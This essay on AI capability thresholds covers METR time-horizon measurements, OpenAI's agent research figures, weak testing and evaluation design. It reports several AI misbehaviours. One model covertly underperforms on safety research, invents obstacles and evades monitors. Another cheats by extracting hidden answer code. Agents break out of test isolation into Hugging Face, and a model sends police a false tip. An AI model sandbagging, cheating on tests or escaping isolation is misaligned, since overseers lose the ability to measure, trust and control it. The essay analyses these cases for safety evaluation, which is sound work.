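Time horizons have become harder to measure as models have improved. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few long tasks that the model could fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged the shortage, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

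On November 20, 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little less than fourfold a year from 2019 to 2025.

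The update also includes tasks that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A researcher has to judge which experiments are worth running, so a model that can complete METR software tasks lasting a working week still falls short of being able to replace a research team.

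### Research tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

On November 18, 2026, OpenAI published figures from its own research. In October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October share varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

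OpenAI's agents thus succeed about half the time on real research tasks that take people two to four hours, whereas GPT-6 Astra reaches the same success rate on METR's tasks at around 40 hours. Part of this tenfold gap arises because METR's testers, like new hires, start each task without background knowledge and so take longer than a researcher who knows the company's code. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite right answer, which much research lacks.

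Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success. The horizons he extrapolated from a general index of AI capability were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. This gap is evidence against extending METR's curve to real workplaces, but not evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, also tried six models on its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index.

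The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone doubled in seven months. A developer deciding when to add safeguards has to plan for the models that will exist when the safeguards are ready.

### Why start from the model

The first argument for capability thresholds is that a model's abilities can outlast human oversight. A user can remove a human check in seconds, as with Claude Code's modes, without changing what the model is able to do. Thieves who copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, get the same abilities without the oversight. A developer who asks what a model could do with nobody watching has prepared for both cases.

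A model's abilities can grow after training, since better tools or instructions may let it do more. This is a reason to test it with good tools and to treat its measured ability as a minimum. The UN's working definition of autonomous weapons is also based on what a system can do, so a state cannot reclassify a drone by writing a new rule for its operators.

Capability also determines whether oversight works. A person can supervise an agent that cannot hide what it is doing, even with fairly crude monitoring. Under Anthropic's policy, developers of early models may therefore argue that the models are safe largely because they cannot commit sabotage unnoticed. As models improve, that argument fails, and the developer has to show that the monitoring is good enough. An oversight-based definition could give an early model and a more capable one the same rating, even though the same monitor would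 catch sabotage only by the early one.

More capable agents also produce more work than people can review. Suppose an agent takes five hours to do a task that would take a person 40, and a careful review of the result takes ten. An agent running day and night would finish nearly five tasks a day, while a reviewer working eight hours wouldn't finish checking one. The company could hire more reviewers or have other models review the work, as Anthropic plans to do with the logs of its AI development. But Anthropic warns in the same policy that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, people have to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

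Restrictions on an agent's surroundings can fail in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A classification based on their declared isolation would have been wrong.

Finally, a developer can test a model's abilities before anyone uses it. Nobody can measure how well customers supervise an agent until they have it, which may be too late if the model could speed up AI research or help attack computer systems.

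### Permissions, and weak systems left alone

A capability rating doesn't show what a particular agent is allowed to do. Two firms can use the same model, one to tidy up draft letters and the other to send payments, and the rating will be the same. As with the invoice agents, the risk also depends on the number of actions, so a weak agent that takes many unchecked actions can do more harm than a more capable one that takes few. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, which required no unusual ability.

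Developers can reply that their frameworks are meant for catastrophes. A weak model may do a great deal of ordinary damage without supervision, but it still can't automate AI research. This is a good defence of the thresholds as a guard against catastrophe, but it doesn't help a bank or a police department, whose losses are more likely to come from many small errors or from one permission the model shouldn't have been given.

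Anthropic's policy also considers more than ability. It lists its thresholds under the heading "capability or usage threshold", and the one for misaligned AI applies only if people rely heavily on a system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The policy's risk reports must also cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", a condition based on use. Such conditions tie the thresholds more closely to real risk, but they bring back the problem of paper compliance, because a company could claim that a model lacks access that the model can get through another program. ExxonMobil avoids some of this confusion by rating capability and permission separately.

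### Weak tests and favourable tasks

A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can easily do so by testing its model badly. An agent with poor tools or too small a computing budget will fail long tasks it could otherwise finish. METR tries to prevent this by using a separate set of practice tasks to choose the software around each model, and by checking afterwards that the agent's budget was large enough. A company has less reason to take these steps when a high score would delay its product.

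The choice of tasks matters as much. With OpenAI's October data, an assessor could report a success rate of 79% by choosing tasks that involve monitoring training runs, or 25% by choosing tasks that involve the code that serves models. If a threshold were set at 50%, the same agents would fall above or below it depending on which tasks the assessor chose.

Models can also raise their scores by cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found a higher rate of detected cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. The estimate of the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. Counting them all as failures may make the model look less capable than it is, because finding a hidden answer also requires some ability.

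The thresholds are also open to interpretation. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High in cyber capability, but after the Hugging Face break-in, experts disagreed about whether the incident showed Critical capability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it didn't, OpenAI had to explain much more about how the threshold works (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic does not commit to particular tests, arguing that nobody can yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle the matter.

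An internal group of OpenAI leaders makes recommendations on safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company certifies its own position on self-improvement. It reports that outside organisations helped test GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. It recommends that independent bodies decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers commit to more concrete thresholds beforehand.

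Developers would find it harder to rely on weak tests or convenient tasks if an outside tester chose the tasks and had full access to the model. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol partly met these conditions. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. An outside tester can also repeat a capability test on the same model a month later, but can't repeat past human approvals to check how carefully people read what they were approving.

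### When a model does worse than it can

A capable model can score low even when the tester is honest and has good tools. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra covertly did worse work on some safety research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research.

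A tester who used only the safety version would have missed more than a third of what the model could do. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. It said the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

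Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related limitations. The company says its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Either would make a reassuring result less reliable, and both are likely to matter more as models improve.

OpenAI's comparison suggests one remedy, since giving a model the same work under different descriptions exposed a gap that a single score would have hidden. But the method fails if the model holds back equally under both descriptions, because the scores would then match and look normal. Human oversight doesn't solve the problem either, because OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

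Success on these tests is therefore stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a week-long task without cheating has shown that it can do so, but a model may fail because it had poor tools, was unlucky or didn't try. A developer can allow for this by requiring evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability and treating an inconclusive test as a reason for caution. OpenAI applied this standard to cybersecurity for a model after GPT-5.6 Sol, when it announced that it could not "rule out" Critical capabilities.
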